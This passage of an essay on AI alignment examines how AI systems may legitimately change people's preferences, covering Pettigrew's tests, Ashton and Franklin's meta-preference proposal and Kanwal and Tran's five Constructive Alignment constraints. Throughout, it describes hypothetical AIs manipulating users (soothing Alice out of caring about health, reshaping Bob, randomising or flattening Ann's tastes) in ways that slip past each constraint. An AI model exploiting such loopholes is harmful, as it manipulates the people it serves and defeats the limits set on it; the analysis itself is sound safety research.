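Most people want protection from some changes to their preferences and help with others. Nora Ammann calls this the problem of legitimate value change, and Carroll and colleagues cite her on how hard it is to specify which influence is legitimate. A theory of legitimacy would help designers only if an AI could apply it. To tell Bob's case from Diana's, the AI would need information beyond their rewards and transitions, such as how the change came about.

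Philosophers have proposed tests for nudges, attempts to steer people's choices without forcing them. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein suggest that a nudge is legitimate if people are better off afterwards by their own judgement. Bob the conspiracy theorist would approve of what happened to him, so this test fails in the cases where the influence worked best. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew requires people to approve both before and after, which protects Bob. ParetoUD generalises this test to long series of actions. Tired Diana's case could still pass Pettigrew's test, because he asks for her overall view, which can give weight to what she wants at other times.

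Pettigrew also proposes that people facing decisions that will change them should take a weighted average of what their different selves want. If we treat the scores from Bob's two outlooks as comparable, doing nothing for ten steps scores highest as long as the original Bob has more than about 65% of the weight. But someone has to set the weights, and Carroll and colleagues point out that reconsidering them at every decision could make a plan inconsistent. For example, once Bob has changed, he may want to give his new self more weight.

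People also care about how they change. Someone may want to quit smoking and be glad afterwards that they did, but still object if an AI got them to quit by lying to them. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that no purely causal method, including path-specific objectives, can account for this. Such methods can at best detect that a recommender changed someone, not whether the person welcomed the change.

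Their alternative is to learn people's meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences. Someone may enjoy a film and wish they didn't. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. A recommender that had learned this could reasonably suggest mushroom recipes. One that only predicted clicks would avoid them, and one that kept preferences unchanged would have no reason to help change that taste.

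Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender should predict how a recommendation would change someone and ask for consent first, much as film ratings warn viewers. It could also show users the preferences it has inferred, so that they could correct them. Asking for consent would work better for large, predictable changes than for gradual ones. If each video shifts someone's preferences by a tiny amount, no single request would seem worth refusing.

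They also concede that a system could first change people's meta-preferences and then obtain their consent honestly. Alice's AI does something like this when it soothes her until she no longer minds wanting fast food. One could appeal to her preferences about her meta-preferences, but the AI might be able to change those too.

Ashton and Franklin, following Pettigrew, think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences and so might be a better guide. But the more stable they are, the sooner the AI can finish learning them, which is a further problem with using them as a source of lasting uncertainty. Ann might tell her robot once that she would like to enjoy mushrooms and never wants it to influence her politics, and the robot might not need to ask again for years. If it had to get her consent every time anyway, it would be deferring because of that rule, and would have to do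 so even if her preferences never changed.

### Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will inevitably influence people and ask designers to govern how they do it. In their Constructive Alignment framework, the AI tries to improve a person's well-being, which it can only estimate, subject to five constraints. They also call these constraints meta-preferences, a term from earlier work by Franklin, Ashton and others. Each constraint addresses a real danger, but an AI that satisfied only one of them could still do harm.

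| Constraint | What it requires | How an AI could satisfy it and do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Conflict among a person's urges, goals, identity and values stays below a limit | Soothe Alice until she stops caring about her health |
| Reflective endorsement | The person has few regrets, judged by their preferences at the end | Turn Bob into someone who approves |
| Bounded influence | The person's expected preferences stay close to what they would be under a reference policy | Push people in opposite directions |
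| Epistemic integrity | Errors in the beliefs that shape preferences don't grow, on average | Change what people care about without saying anything false |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less sure the AI is of what people want, the more it preserves their options | Become confident |

The constraints are stronger together. Bob would probably endorse his new outlook, but epistemic integrity should prevent the AI from feeding him false theories, and bounded influence should prevent it from changing him so much. Bounded influence is very important because an AI could pass the endorsement test by changing the person whose endorsement it needs, as it can with the final reward objective.

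Bounded influence measures, at each step, the distance between the person's average preferences under the AI's policy and under the reference policy. This distance must stay below a cap at every step, and its sum over all steps must stay within a budget. The sum penalises lasting changes heavily. A tutor who made a child 0.1 units fonder of chemistry for 1,000 days would use 100 units of the budget, while a video site that shifted the child's interests by a full unit for a week would use only 7. The cap might stop the video site, but Kanwal and Tran don't specify its size, the budget, the other limits or how to measure distance. They say these choices involve value judgements and need further research.

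They also acknowledge that leaving people alone is the wrong standard when their preferences reflect addiction, discrimination or violence, and that an AI might then need to intervene to protect people's agency. Many people would agree about addiction, but an AI allowed to intervene needs some way to decide whose preferences are distorted, and those people will often disagree with its decision.

Using averages creates a more serious gap. If a robot tossed a coin to decide whether to make Ann devoted to tea or to coffee, her average preference would not change, and the robot would have used none of its budget. Comparing the full range of possible preferences would close this gap. Carroll and colleagues' constrained objective does that, but it allows no difference, so designers would need to decide how much difference to tolerate.

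Empowerment under uncertainty is the constraint closest to the argument from changing preferences. It applies when preferences are unstable over the relevant period, even if the AI knows exactly what someone wants today. Changes in Ann's preferences would therefore give her robot a direct reason to keep her options open, including the option to correct the robot later.

But the constraint loosens as the robot becomes more confident, so the robot could gain freedom by making Ann more predictable. In the random-step model, her taste is as likely to move one way as the other. If the robot stopped it from moving, her average preference would be the same as if the robot had done nothing, so the change measured under bounded influence would be zero. The robot wouldn't need to tell her anything false or create inner conflict, and she might well approve in the end. It could satisfy the first four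 constraints and become almost certain of what she wants, and it would then have little reason under the fifth to preserve her options.
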